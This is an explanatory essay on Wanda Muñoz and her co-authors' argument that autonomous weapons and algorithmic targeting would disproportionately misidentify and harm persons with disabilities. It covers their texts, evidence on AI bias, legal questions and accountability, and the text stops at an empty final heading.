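# Wanda Muñoz on disability rights and the risks of algorithmic targeting

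## Who Wanda Muñoz is and what her argument claims

Wanda Muñoz Jaime is a Mexican consultant and campaigner who works on disability rights, support for people injured in war, and the rules that govern weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). In her writing with several co-authors, she argues that autonomous weapons would kill and injure persons with disabilities disproportionately. An autonomous weapon, roughly, is one that uses sensors and software to pick out and attack targets after a person has switched it on. Muñoz and her co-authors want states to agree to a treaty on these weapons, in talks where persons with disabilities have a say.

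### From landmines to AI

Muñoz came to the subject through projects that supported people injured by mines and other explosives. In a 2020 interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, an organisation founded by women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, she said she had started working on disability rights and help for war victims 15 years earlier. She turned to disarmament because so many of the people she supported were women and children who had never fought. She first worked on implementing the Mine Ban Treaty, then joined the campaign for a treaty against cluster munitions, where she helped develop the provisions on assistance to victims.

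The interview also shows where her way of reasoning comes from. She said that both men and women had lost limbs and livelihoods to mines, but that some husbands had then left their injured wives to raise the children alone. The disadvantages of poverty, disability and sex made one another worse. Scholars call this intersectionality, and the idea recurs throughout her later writing on weapons.

Muñoz moved from the cluster munitions campaign to SEHLAC, the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean, which brings together human rights professionals and civil society groups working on disarmament. SEHLAC is a member of Stop Killer Robots, the main international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The coalition includes over 270 organisations in more than 70 countries, according to its statement to the UN's disarmament committee, *80th session of the United Nations General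 Assembly, First Committee* (2025).

Muñoz began working on AI in 2017, according to *Wanda Muñoz*, her entry in A+ Alliance's directory of specialists. She first looked at how autonomous weapons fit with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, and later took up AI and human rights more broadly. In 2020 Mexico's foreign ministry nominated her as an independent expert to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum, where she led the design of a research project on gender equality and diversity in AI. She also belongs to the Feminist AI Research Network, which TecScience describes as pursuing a research agenda designed by and for women. None of these is an engineering post, and she relies on other people's research into how AI systems fail for the technical side of her case.

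### Three texts

Muñoz has set out the argument about disability in three co-written texts. *Los riegos de las armas autónomas*, which she wrote with Díaz, is a booklet for general readers in Latin America that SEHLAC issued in 2020. (The title misprints *riesgos*, "risks".) Muñoz and Díaz define twenty terms and then answer seven questions. One question, answered in about three pages, is about disability. The others deal with women, LGBTI+ people, people with dark skin, and Afro-descendant and Indigenous peoples. The region had no significant autonomous weapons programmes, so they explain how weapons developed elsewhere might arrive through police forces that bought or copied them, smuggling to armed groups, or border patrols against migrants. An English version followed in 2021.

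In March 2021 the two published a chapter whose title translates as "Autonomous weapons: the unacceptable reproduction of systems of oppression in military technology". It appeared in *Discapacidad, conflicto armado y construcción de paz* ("Disability, armed conflict and peacebuilding"), a book from the Universidad Nacional de Colombia. Muñoz and her co-authors later credited the chapter as the source of their list of people whom a weapon might misread, although the booklet already contained a shorter list.

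The fullest version is an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, which went online in November 2022 and into a 2023 issue on persons with disabilities in armed conflict. In it Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of autonomous weapons*, spread the case over 28 pages. The four authors appear in alphabetical order, with Muñoz last:

- Mariana Díaz Figueroa, the co-author of the earlier texts, is a Mexican feminist lawyer with a disability who teaches at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and at Mexico's judicial training school.
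- Anderson Henao Orozco is a Colombian social worker and researcher in critical disability studies. He is blind.
- Jesús Martínez, from El Salvador, survived an anti-personnel mine and campaigns for the rights of persons with disabilities and conflict survivors. He belongs to SEHLAC, as Muñoz does.

Henao and Martínez had already contributed to the 2020 booklet, so the article came from an existing group of colleagues. The four paid for the work themselves, with a contribution from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Muñoz is a member of that campaign, and the article is advocacy as well as scholarship, ending with a call for the kind of treaty the campaign seeks. Cambridge University Press publishes the journal on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which does not necessarily share its authors' opinions.

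### What an autonomous weapon does

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues use the ICRC's definition, in which a person first launches or activates the weapon, such as a drone that will circle over a stretch of road. The drone's sensors, perhaps a camera and a heat detector, collect data on whatever passes below. Software compares the data with a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of thing the weapon should hit. The profile might be the shape and engine heat of a tank for a weapon used against vehicles, or an upright figure carrying something long for one used against people. If the match is close enough, the weapon applies force. The user, in the ICRC's words, "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", nor the exact time and place of the strike.

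An anti-personnel mine works in a similar but very crude way. Its sensor is a pressure plate, its target profile is a weight, and a child's step can set it off as well as a soldier's. This similarity makes the move from mine clearance to AI less odd than it looks.

The comparison with the profile matters most for the argument about disability, because it is the weapon's only way to tell a fighter from a civilian. If the software misclassifies a person, for example by labeling a civilian a "threat", no human reviews the error before the strike.

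Definitions of autonomous weapons differ, which affects what a treaty would cover. In the booklet, Muñoz and Díaz call a weapon autonomous if it could select and attack targets "without meaningful human control". Applying that definition requires a judgement about how much control is enough. The ICRC's definition is wider because it depends only on who or what picks the specific target. It includes some weapons that few people want to ban, such as a ship's defensive gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles. The 2022 article also drops the word "lethal", which the UN talks use, because whether a weapon kills depends on the weapon and on how someone uses it.

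A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes targets or ranks threats for a person to approve or reject. Muñoz made this distinction at a live panel in Mexico City in 2025, recorded in *AI in Gaza* from the podcast Computer Says Maybe. Her example was Lavender, an Israeli military system. Another panellist, Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights organisation Access Now, described it as scoring Palestinians in Gaza from zero to 100 on the likelihood that they belonged to Hamas. Muñoz put the average time between recommendation and attack at about 20 seconds. She argued that nobody can check in that time whether an attack is lawful, so the soldier merely pushes the button, and the army can still say a human made the decision.

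She may well be right about the 20 seconds, but the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons still matters for reading her work. Most documented military use of AI against people involves decision-support systems, as she said on the panel. The three texts are mainly about autonomous weapons, which nobody had used on a large scale when she and her co-authors wrote.

### Disability and ableism

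The authors take their idea of disability from the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), the UN treaty adopted in 2006. Under the CRPD, persons with disabilities are people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments who, when they meet barriers in society, may be unable to take part in it on an equal basis with others. On this view, disability results from an impairment combined with a barrier. For example, a woman who uses a wheelchair can reach an air-raid shelter that has a ramp but not one that has only stairs. Technology can be a barrier too, and a targeting system that treats an unusual way of moving as suspicious would be one.

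Ableism is the system of values behind many such barriers. Catalina Devandas-Aguilar, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, defined it in 2019 as one that treats certain typical features of body and mind as essential to a life of value. It need not involve hostility. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues report first-hand testimony from people who could not open a bank account because the bank could not take their fingerprints or other biometric data. The procedure's designers had assumed that customers would have typical hands. The booklet calls this assumption a "standard" of person and predicts that weapons makers will train their systems on data about that person.

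### The argument in outline

Across the three texts the argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems carry social bias. People who grew up in unequal societies build them and train them on data that reflects the same prejudices. Researchers have documented the results in civilian fields such as employment and education, and weapons that use similar techniques would show similar bias.
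2. Armed forces and police already harm persons with disabilities disproportionately. These are the institutions that would own the weapons, since arms made for armies tend to reach police forces later.
3. War cuts persons with disabilities off from aid and from justice. They have more trouble than others in getting food, shelter and medical care during a conflict, and in bringing a case after it. A weapon whose user did not choose the target would make it harder still to hold anyone responsible.
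4. Persons with disabilities are absent from the rule-making. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. As of September 2022, the authors write, no organisation representing persons with disabilities had taken part in those meetings.

Therefore states need a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and persons with disabilities must have a part in making it.

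The premises about bias in AI, the record of armies and police, and the loss of aid and justice all concern how much harm the weapons would do and to whom. The authors think these factors compound one another, because a biased institution would be using a biased system and the people harmed would have no court to appeal to afterwards. The absence of people with disabilities from rule-making supports the demand for participation even if the weapons turn out to be accurate, because the authors treat consultation as a right. The 2020 booklet did not yet make this point about the treaty talks, and based its case for a ban on the dangers of the weapons.

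Much of the reasoning is also prediction. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues grant that nobody has documented bias in autonomous weapons, because the weapons have not been used on a large scale, and they infer it from bias in civilian AI. They write that it would be "intellectually dishonest" to deny that the same bias would carry over. Several governments, including Australia, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, had rejected earlier calls for treaty negotiations as premature. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues answer that states banned mines and cluster munitions only after those weapons had caused many casualties, and that the known risks are reason enough to act sooner this time.

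Their demands have shifted a little. The booklet calls on Latin American and Caribbean states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons through a new treaty and national laws. The article calls for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations that would guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. It also calls for negotiations outside the CCW, where the authors had given up hope of a result. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

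By the 2025 panel, Muñoz thought that governments had heard the arguments but lacked the will to act on them. According to Computer Says Maybe, she did not expect Russia, Israel or the United States to change. She wanted campaigners to press countries such as Canada and France, which in her account present themselves as champions of "responsible AI" at one conference and stall at the next by asking for another expert panel or report. She had also asked officials, including some from UNESCO, why their frameworks for ethical AI exempt the military, and they told her it was outside their mandate. She thought this was backwards, because people worry that a biased system might keep someone out of school but don't examine the same kind of system where it might kill. She listed disability among the documented biases, along with race and gender, but the panel was about Gaza and she did not develop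 the point.

Support for a treaty has grown since the article came out. Muñoz and her co-authors counted 83 states in favour in September 2022. Howard and Bernasky's *Disability Rights, Autonomous Weapons, and Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that around 120 now support a binding agreement in principle, and that the number ready to start formal negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 at a CCW session in March 2026. The draft text in those talks now combines prohibitions and regulations, as Muñoz and her co-authors asked. Human Rights Watch welcomed this structure in a statement from 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). There has been less progress on the participation of persons with disabilities. In June 2026 Howard and Bernasky, who run a disability and disarmament initiative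 at Cape Breton University in Canada, were still asking for the meetings to be accessible to them, and for the weapons' effects on them to be an agenda item in any negotiation.

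## How a targeting system could misread a person with a disability

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues list eight things about persons with disabilities that, in their view, an autonomous weapon would certainly not take into account. Five come almost unchanged from the 2020 booklet by Muñoz and Díaz. The other three, on face, fingerprint and voice recognition, were added later. The list is arranged mostly by type of impairment, but the risk is easier to judge from where in the weapon's operation the error would arise and whether it would make an attack more or less likely.

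### Where the errors would arise

A targeting system could misread some people because of their bodies or how they move. A person who uses a wheelchair, walking stick, walker or crutches differs from most pedestrians in height, speed and ability to react. Software that learned what civilians look like from footage of people walking may have few similar examples to compare them with. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the point to software that analyses gait or predicts where someone is heading. Such software could misjudge people with Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy, whose posture may be unusual, or people with quadriplegia, who can move very little.

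A targeting system could also misread an object that a person carries. In a December 2021 report, Gerard Quinn, who succeeded Devandas-Aguilar as the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, doubted that a weapon directed by AI could tell whether an assistive device made its user a threat. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a system that mistakes a shiny metal cane, held close to the body, for a gun. This is probably the most plausible part of the argument, because any target profile for an armed person has to include something like a long, thin object, and a crutch can look much like a rifle from a distance.

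A person with a disability may also be unable to respond to a warning. A deaf person cannot hear a spoken command, a blind person cannot see a signal, and a colour-blind person may confuse one light with another. Someone with an intellectual disability may not understand an order in time. These problems arise only with weapons that give warnings, which an armed robot at a checkpoint might do but a drone circling over a road normally would not. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues point out that a deaf person may also miss the sounds that prompt others to take cover, but this risk has little to do with AI, since it exists in ordinary shelling too.

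Behaviour is even harder to interpret. A person with a psychosocial disability might shout, move suddenly or not respond at all, and a system that scores people for hostility might treat any of these as a sign of it. This fear has a basis, because soldiers and police officers have killed people for similar reasons.

The later additions concern biometrics. Face or iris recognition may fail for people whose eyes point in different directions or who cannot hold their head straight. Taking fingerprints from a person with spasticity can be practically impossible. Voice recognition may reject someone who speaks slowly or without the expected tone. The authors add that these problems can combine in one person, such as an Indigenous woman with a hearing impairment who needs to sign in her own language.

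The importance of the risk of misreading depends on the target profile. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Machines not targeting people*, a podcast from the British disarmament group Article 36, distinguish broad profiles from narrow ones. A heat shape could be used to target anyone, while biometrics could single out particular individuals or groups. A weapon that attacks every warm body in an area does not misclassify persons with disabilities in particular, because it does not distinguish between people. The argument about misreading applies to a more selective weapon that is meant to pick out armed or hostile people, which a government would also be more likely to defend as lawful.

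### Missed or mistaken

An error can save a person's life or end it, depending on what the weapon is set to do. If the target profile is an upright figure carrying something long, a man in a wheelchair does not fit it, so the weapon does not attack him. Suppose instead that the weapon is set to attack military lorries but hold fire when civilians are close by. If the same man is beside a lorry and the software fails to detect him, it finds no civilians and the weapon attacks.

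The same goes for biometrics. Most of the article's cases are failed matches, where a scanner gets no usable fingerprint or a camera cannot match a face to its record. If a weapon is searching for a named person, a failed match means no attack, and the danger comes from a false match with someone else. But a failed match could get a person killed at the gate of a base where an armed system treats everyone it does not recognise as hostile. The people in the article who could not open a bank account had experienced failed matches, so their experience is a good analogy for the gate but a poor one for the search for a named person. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues do not separate the two. Human Rights Watch distinguishes failing to detect a civilian from mistaking a person for a military target, and warns that either error could lead to an unlawful use of force.

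### The evidence from civilian AI

The authors' main evidence from civilian systems is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known test of three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and had a dermatologist settle each person's skin type. They compared error rates for four groups.

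| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The 2022 article quotes the highest error rates for two of these groups, 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The two figures come from different companies' programs, but the gap between these groups within IBM's program alone was 34.4 percentage points. The pattern also held among the South African pictures, which were of good and consistent quality, so poor photographs do not explain it. All the photographs were posed portraits, and the researchers expected error rates to be higher on less tidy images, like those a drone would collect.

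Muñoz has not always reported the study accurately. In her 2020 interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, she gave error rates of 1% for white men, 19% for Black men and 35% for Black women. The first and last are the highest rates in *Gender Shades* for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, rounded. The 19% is wrong, since the rate for darker-skinned men was never above 12% and Face++ did slightly better on them than on lighter-skinned men. The mistake may have come from the paper's figure of 19.2 percentage points, which is the largest gap in error rates between darker and lighter faces with both sexes combined. The booklet repeats the three numbers and credits them to a newspaper. By 2022 the authors were citing the paper itself and no longer gave the 19% figure.

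A more serious problem is that Muñoz spoke in the interview of errors in "identifying" people, while the programs in the study only guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work. Elsewhere in the booklet, Muñoz and Díaz cite better evidence, a 2019 US federal study of face recognition itself. They report that it found up to 100 times as many errors for dark-skinned men and Asian people as for white men. Face recognition is closer to what a weapon would have to do to find a named person, but these findings concern race, and neither study tested anything to do with disability.

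The evidence supports the general claim that image software can work well on average and badly for a particular group. The authors' conclusion also depends on two reasonable assumptions, that persons with disabilities are such a group and that weapons would have the same fault. Neither Díaz Figueroa and colleagues nor Human Rights Watch gives a measured error rate for wheelchair users, people on crutches or anyone else with a disability. Researchers could measure one without using a weapon, by running current detection software over footage of people with and without mobility aids and counting how often it missed people in each group and how often it reported a gun that was not there. This would strengthen the argument more than another study of faces, especially as the programs in *Gender Shades* date from 2017 and are a poor guide to error rates today.

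Tests in peaceful streets would also miss one kind of error. The article cites the Argentine researcher Vanina Martínez, who distinguishes bias against groups of people from bias that comes from context. Developers build a system using data from part of the real world, and war keeps producing situations outside that part. For example, the training data is unlikely to include someone who lost a leg last month and gets around on a length of pipe.

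### Why more data may not be enough

Collecting more images of persons with disabilities may not solve the problem. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite a passage from *Disability, Bias, and AI*, a 2019 report by Meredith Whittaker and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. The report argues that datasets rest on rigid categories, and that disability does not fit into them however many categories a developer adds. Two people with the same diagnosis may move quite differently. Many impairments are invisible, and as Human Rights Watch notes, some vary over time or matter only in certain surroundings. Adding a thousand pictures labelled "wheelchair user" teaches the software about typical wheelchair users, which may not help an untypical one.

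Campaigners keep retelling a story from research on self-driving cars because it illustrates so well how a system could misread a person with a disability. In *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto, describes a friend with cerebral palsy who uses his feet to push himself backwards in his wheelchair, faster than most pedestrians and on a path that can look erratic. Passers-by sometimes misread him too, doubting that he is competent or sober, and grab the chair to turn it round. *Addressing disability and ableist bias in AVs*, from the US disability rights organisation DREDF, recounts that a researcher showed a driving model images of a friend who travels in this way. The model did not recognise a person and indicated that the car should go through the intersection, where it would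 have hit her.

Human Rights Watch almost certainly tells the same story, without naming the scholar. It adds that the model predicted the wheelchair would go forwards and that more data only increased the model's confidence, which is the detail that matters most for Whittaker's argument. Most wheelchairs do go forwards, so more examples strengthen a prediction that is wrong in this case.

The story partly supports the claim that adding data is not enough. Footage of people travelling backwards might well have fixed this error, but somebody has to know about an unusual case before they can film it, and there will always be another one. The story is also a single anecdote, and DREDF calls evidence of this kind "anecdotal".

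The example applies less clearly to weapons. A car harms someone by failing to notice them and driving on, whereas a weapon that attacks people has to detect a target first. Human Rights Watch says the model "would have used force" against the person in the wheelchair, but a weapon that did not recognise her as a person might well ignore her. The closer military parallel is the man beside the lorry, whom the software misses when it checks for civilians.

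### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to separate how many errors a weapon makes from who suffers them. Imagine that a system screens 10,000 civilians, 500 of whom have disabilities. It wrongly marks 1% of those without disabilities as threats, and 5% of those with them. That makes 95 errors in the larger group and 25 in the smaller one. Persons with disabilities are 5% of the civilians and bear about 21% of the errors. (Real systems can be more lopsided than this. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs in *Gender Shades* and at least 61% of the errors.)

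Now suppose that engineers halve both error rates. The total number of errors falls from 120 to 60, and errors affecting persons with disabilities fall from 25 to 12 or 13. Fewer people are harmed, but the harm is just as unequal, because persons with disabilities still account for 21% of the errors and each of them is still five times as likely as anyone else to be a victim.

### Soldiers make mistakes too

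The strongest objection to this argument is that humans are also biased, and that machines might make fewer mistakes. The United States raised a version of this objection at the UN talks in a 2018 working paper, which said that automating target identification could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. A tired, frightened soldier may well mistake a crutch for a weapon and shoot, whereas a drone can wait and look again because it has no crew at risk.

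Díaz Figueroa and colleagues accept that people have the same biases, but say this is no excuse for letting machines reproduce and escalate them. They do not compare human and machine error rates, so it is hard to say who would be better off. The invented example could also include two groups of soldiers who screen the same 10,000 civilians.

| Who does the screening | Error rates (without / with disabilities) | Errors, without disabilities | Errors, with disabilities | Total |
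|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 1% / 5% | 95 | 25 | 120 |
| Soldiers, case A | 2% / 4% | 190 | 20 | 210 |
| Soldiers, case B | 3% / 15% | 285 | 75 | 360 |

In case A, the weapon cuts the total number of victims by more than 40%, yet more persons with disabilities become victims than before. An army that looked only at the total would count this as progress. Case B is uncomfortable for the authors. Soldiers in that case do so much worse than the weapon that using it spares 50 persons with disabilities, and anyone who opposes it because of bias has to explain why those 50 should become victims. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but the authors' evidence that soldiers and police already treat persons with disabilities badly makes case B easier to believe.

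Muñoz and Díaz have two replies. One is that a biased system could affect far more people than a biased person, and without the social controls that restrain human behaviour. This argument has considerable merit. If one soldier mistakes a crutch for a rifle, the next may not, but every drone with the same software is liable to repeat the error. Cheap weapons might also lead armies to screen many more people. If the weapon in the table screened 40,000 civilians of the same mix instead of 10,000, it would make 480 errors, more than either group of soldiers. But scale also helps with corrections. Engineers can test software on thousands of recorded scenes before anyone uses it, and one update can repair every copy, whereas an army's prejudices can't be corrected all at once.

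They also reply that a court can punish a soldier but not a machine. This is a serious point about what happens after an error, but it does not show that machines would make more errors.

The booklet also says that human judgement of people and situations is impossible to program into a robot. That claim is now too strong, because ordinary AI models can correctly describe a clear photograph of a man on crutches. It is less certain that the software in a cheap drone could do so through smoke from several hundred metres away. Minor and colleagues discuss a South Korean sentry gun that could fire without human intervention. Its customers asked the maker to add a human approval step because they worried that the gun might make a mistake.

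### "Indiscriminate by nature"

In their boldest legal claim, Díaz Figueroa and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons are biased and cannot recognise the features of persons with disabilities, and so "may be indiscriminate by nature", like anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. If that were right, the weapons would already be illegal, whatever states agreed in future talks.

Under customary international humanitarian law and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The usual examples are a long-range rocket too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city, and a germ that spreads from soldiers to civilians. Lawyers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, so a bad outcome in one attack is not enough to make it indiscriminate.

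Unequal error rates alone would not make a weapon fail this test. The weapon in the example spares 99% of civilians without disabilities and 95% of those with them, so it does distinguish civilians from fighters, though less reliably for civilians with disabilities. A weapon could fail if its error rates were so high that its users could not direct it at fighters, but it would then fail even if the errors fell equally on everyone. The hardest case is a system that misidentified nearly every crutch as a rifle. A lawyer could argue that it was incapable of distinguishing civilians in a town full of war amputees, and that using it there would be unlawful. It would be harder to show that the weapon was unlawful everywhere.

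The authors seem to have conflated two different faults. A mine is indiscriminate because it explodes under anyone who steps on it, whereas a system that errs five times as often on persons with disabilities is discriminatory, which is covered by other legal rules. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits "adverse distinction" in the treatment of protected civilians, and the article quotes Quinn's view that the prohibition is broad enough to cover disability. Human Rights Watch bases its case on the human rights principle of non-discrimination, which fits better. An army that used a weapon it knew misidentified canes as guns would also have a weak defense under the separate duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

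Richard Moyes of Article 36, an ally of the campaign, is more cautious about what the law already forbids. In the podcast with Minor and colleagues, he argues for a complete ban on systems that target people, partly because of the risk of prejudiced targeting. But he does not think existing law straightforwardly requires a ban, and he bases his case on morality and precaution.

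## Why the harm would fall unequally

A targeting system could make mistakes at the same rate for everyone and still harm persons with disabilities more than others, because they may find it harder to get away before an attack and to get treatment or justice after it. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues add that armies and police forces "already disproportionately kill persons with disabilities", citing cases from Colombia, Gaza, Cameroon, the United States and Jerusalem. Only some of these cases involve anything like a misclassification.

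### Deliberate killing

During Colombia's internal conflict, soldiers killed civilians and presented them as enemies killed in combat, a practice Colombians call "false positives". The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that judges crimes from the conflict, puts the number of possible cases at 6,402. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite a study by the Universidad de los Andes that found the dead included deaf people and people with intellectual disabilities, bipolar disorder, epilepsy and osteoporosis. Soldiers pretended to recruit people with intellectual disabilities, then executed them. Nobody knows what share of the 6,402 had a disability, because the court's figures do not include disability status.

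Although this is the worst of the cases, it is the weakest precedent for autonomous weapons. The soldiers knew that their victims were civilians, not guerrillas, and chose some of them because they were easy to deceive, so better sensors would not have prevented the killings. The case does show that an army may lie about whom it has killed. Autonomous weapons might make such lies easier, since officers could blame the software for a death they had intended, although the weapon's data might also expose them.

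### Warnings that do not arrive

In Gaza, 23 persons with disabilities died and about 50 were injured during Israel's 2014 operation Protective Edge, according to a Palestinian report that the article cites. The report attributes this to telephone and leaflet warnings reaching persons with disabilities less often than other people. The count does not show a disproportionate effect, because more than 2,000 Palestinians died, and 23 is about 1% of that total, well below any likely share of persons with disabilities in the population. However, many such deaths probably went unrecorded.

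Warnings failed again in the war that began in 2023. Heba Hagrass, the current UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, said in The Global Observatory's interview *It Is Time for a Disability, Peace, and Security Agenda* (2025) that persons with disabilities in Gaza were not receiving evacuation notices. She said they also need more time to leave because they may have to prepare a wheelchair or other device. One man with a visual impairment, an advocate and father of four, had received no warning in a form he could use and died at home when bombs hit his neighbourhood.

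All of this affects who is still there when an autonomous weapon arrives, however the weapon chooses its targets. The earlier invented example had 10,000 civilians, 500 of them with disabilities. Suppose a warning comes first, and 90% of the people without disabilities get out but only half of those with disabilities do.

| | Still in the area | Errors at 1% for everyone | Errors at 1% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
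| Without disabilities | 950 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| With disabilities | 250 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Share with disabilities | 21% | 21% | 57% |

Even if the software were equally likely to misread everyone, persons with disabilities would bear 21% of the errors, although they were 5% of the original population. If it were five times as likely to misread them, they would bear 57%. This is what the authors mean by one disadvantage compounding another. The warning still helps, since it cuts total errors from 120 to 22. But a commander who assumed that anyone left in the area must be hostile would undo much of that benefit.

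### Misread behaviour

The Cameroonian case is closer to misclassification. Soldiers from the Rapid Intervention Battalion shot a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues take the case from a 2021 submission by Human Rights Watch.

The Jerusalem shooting is better documented, though the article wrongly dates a news report about it to June 2021, while its own footnote gives October 2020. Israeli police killed Eyad al-Hallaq, a 32-year-old autistic Palestinian man, on 30 May 2020 as he was on his way to the special needs school where he studied and worked. Adalah, the legal organisation that represented his parents, describes the shooting in *Israeli Supreme Court upholds State Attorney's decision not to appeal acquittal* (2024). In its account, two officers shouted and ran towards him, and he fled. The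 commander fired at him and missed or wounded him. Al-Hallaq hid in a rubbish shed, where the other officer shot him twice, the second time as he lay injured on the ground.

Prosecutors charged that officer with reckless manslaughter, but the Jerusalem District Court acquitted him on 6 July 2023. The court found that he "made an honest mistake" in thinking he faced an armed terrorist, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli court acquits officer of killing autistic Palestinian*. The state declined to appeal, and in April 2024 the Supreme Court refused to intervene.

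In both cases, armed men mistook a sign of disability (silence or running away in fear) for a sign of danger. Software could make the same mistake if its developers treated running away as hostile, or trained it on records in which officers had labelled disabled people as threats. It is an open question whether developers would do either, and two deaths are too few to show how often soldiers or police make this mistake.

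### The American estimate

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues write that persons with disabilities make up between 30% and 50% of all the people police kill in the United States, "based on an analysis of police brutality" between 2013 and 2015. Their source, a white paper from the Ruderman Family Foundation, a US disability organisation, does not support that description of the estimate's basis. In *Media Coverage of Law Enforcement Use of Force and Disability*, Perry and Carter-Long (2016) analysed how journalists had covered police violence in those years, with eight selected cases in detail, but their estimate did not come from that analysis.

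They say "nobody knows" how often police use force against disabled civilians. They list other people's counts, which range from 27% to 81%, and conclude that it is "safe to say" the answer is a third to a half. None of these counts measured disability as a whole. The 27% covers only mental health problems among people killed in 2015. The 81% comes from 358 shootings by officers in San Diego County and includes people who were on drugs but had no mental illness. A newspaper in Maine found mental illness in 42% of killings over about a decade.

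The estimate that a third to a half of people killed by police are disabled may still be about right. Perry and Carter-Long define disability broadly enough to include the asthma and diabetes of Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. But a broad definition also raises the number of people counted as disabled in the general population. They cite an official figure of one in five adults. If the two figures were comparable, which is doubtful, disabled people would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as common among those killed by police as among adults in general.

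Newer counts of police killings do not resolve the question because they cover only mental illness. Axios' *New data show deadly police encounters hit decade-high in 2024* (2025) reports signs of mental illness in one in five of the people killed whose mental state was known. Prison Policy Initiative, a US research group, also gives 20% for 2025, or 26% with substance use included. Arrest figures allow a proper comparison between disabled people and others. *Structural ableism in public health and healthcare* reports that 42.7% of disabled Americans have been arrested by the age of 28, against 29.7% of others. Although these figures cover arrests rather than killings, they are better evidence of unequal treatment by police than the estimate in the article.

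Even an accurate death rate would mix different kinds of event. In the most common kind of killing in the 2015 databases, as Perry and Carter-Long describe it, someone in a mental health crisis picks up a weapon, which may be a household tool, and an officer shoots them. Software could identify the weapon correctly in such a case, but the danger is that a machine might be unable to calm the person down. A case from Miami in 2011, which the article does not mention, is closer to a recognition error. Police beat Gilberto Powell, a man with Down syndrome, after seeing a bulge in his trousers, caused by a colostomy bag, that they said might be a gun.

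### After the attack

The article cites a 2015 survey by the aid organisation Handicap International, in which 54% of respondents with disabilities reported direct physical harm, sometimes including a new impairment. In the same survey, 38% reported harm to their mental health and 27% reported psychological, physical or sexual abuse. Three quarters said they lacked adequate access to basic assistance such as water, shelter, food and health care, which people need after surviving an attack.

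Díaz Figueroa and colleagues give no matching figures for people without disabilities, so the survey shows severe hardship but not how unequal it was. Hagrass's interview with The Global Observatory shows the inequality more clearly. An air strike in Gaza destroyed the wheelchair of a 14-year-old girl with cerebral palsy. Her parents had to carry her as the family fled south, and she told her mother to leave her behind.

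Survivors may also want someone held responsible for the attack. The authors argue that autonomy would make this harder, and Human Rights Watch explains why in more detail. A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may be unable to foresee what it will attack, and nobody can punish a machine. Suing the manufacturer may not work either. US law generally protects a defence contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Victims would also need money and access to technical evidence. Persons with disabilities face a further barrier, since a Geneva Academy study cited in the article found that courts systematically fail to make proceedings accessible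 to them.

The gap in responsibility is real but may be narrower than this suggests. If tests had shown that a weapon often misidentified crutches as rifles, a commander who sent it into a town with many amputees could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The gap is widest when nobody has tested the weapon, which gives armies an incentive not to test.

The authors' example of failed accountability is a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general called it an "honest mistake". The Pentagon disciplined nobody and said it was considering "condolence payments", which the families were still waiting for when the authors wrote. The case shows that victims of remote attacks already often get no justice, but it isn't evidence that autonomy causes impunity, because people chose the target.

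It also weakens the authors' reply that courts can at least punish biased humans. Nobody was disciplined over the Kabul strike, and the Jerusalem court that acquitted al-Hallaq's killer used the same phrase, "honest mistake". Human Rights Watch makes the more careful claim that people can understand and face the consequences of what they do. Autonomous weapons would remove that possibility, though many victims already had little chance of seeing anyone held to account.

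### Is a treaty premature?

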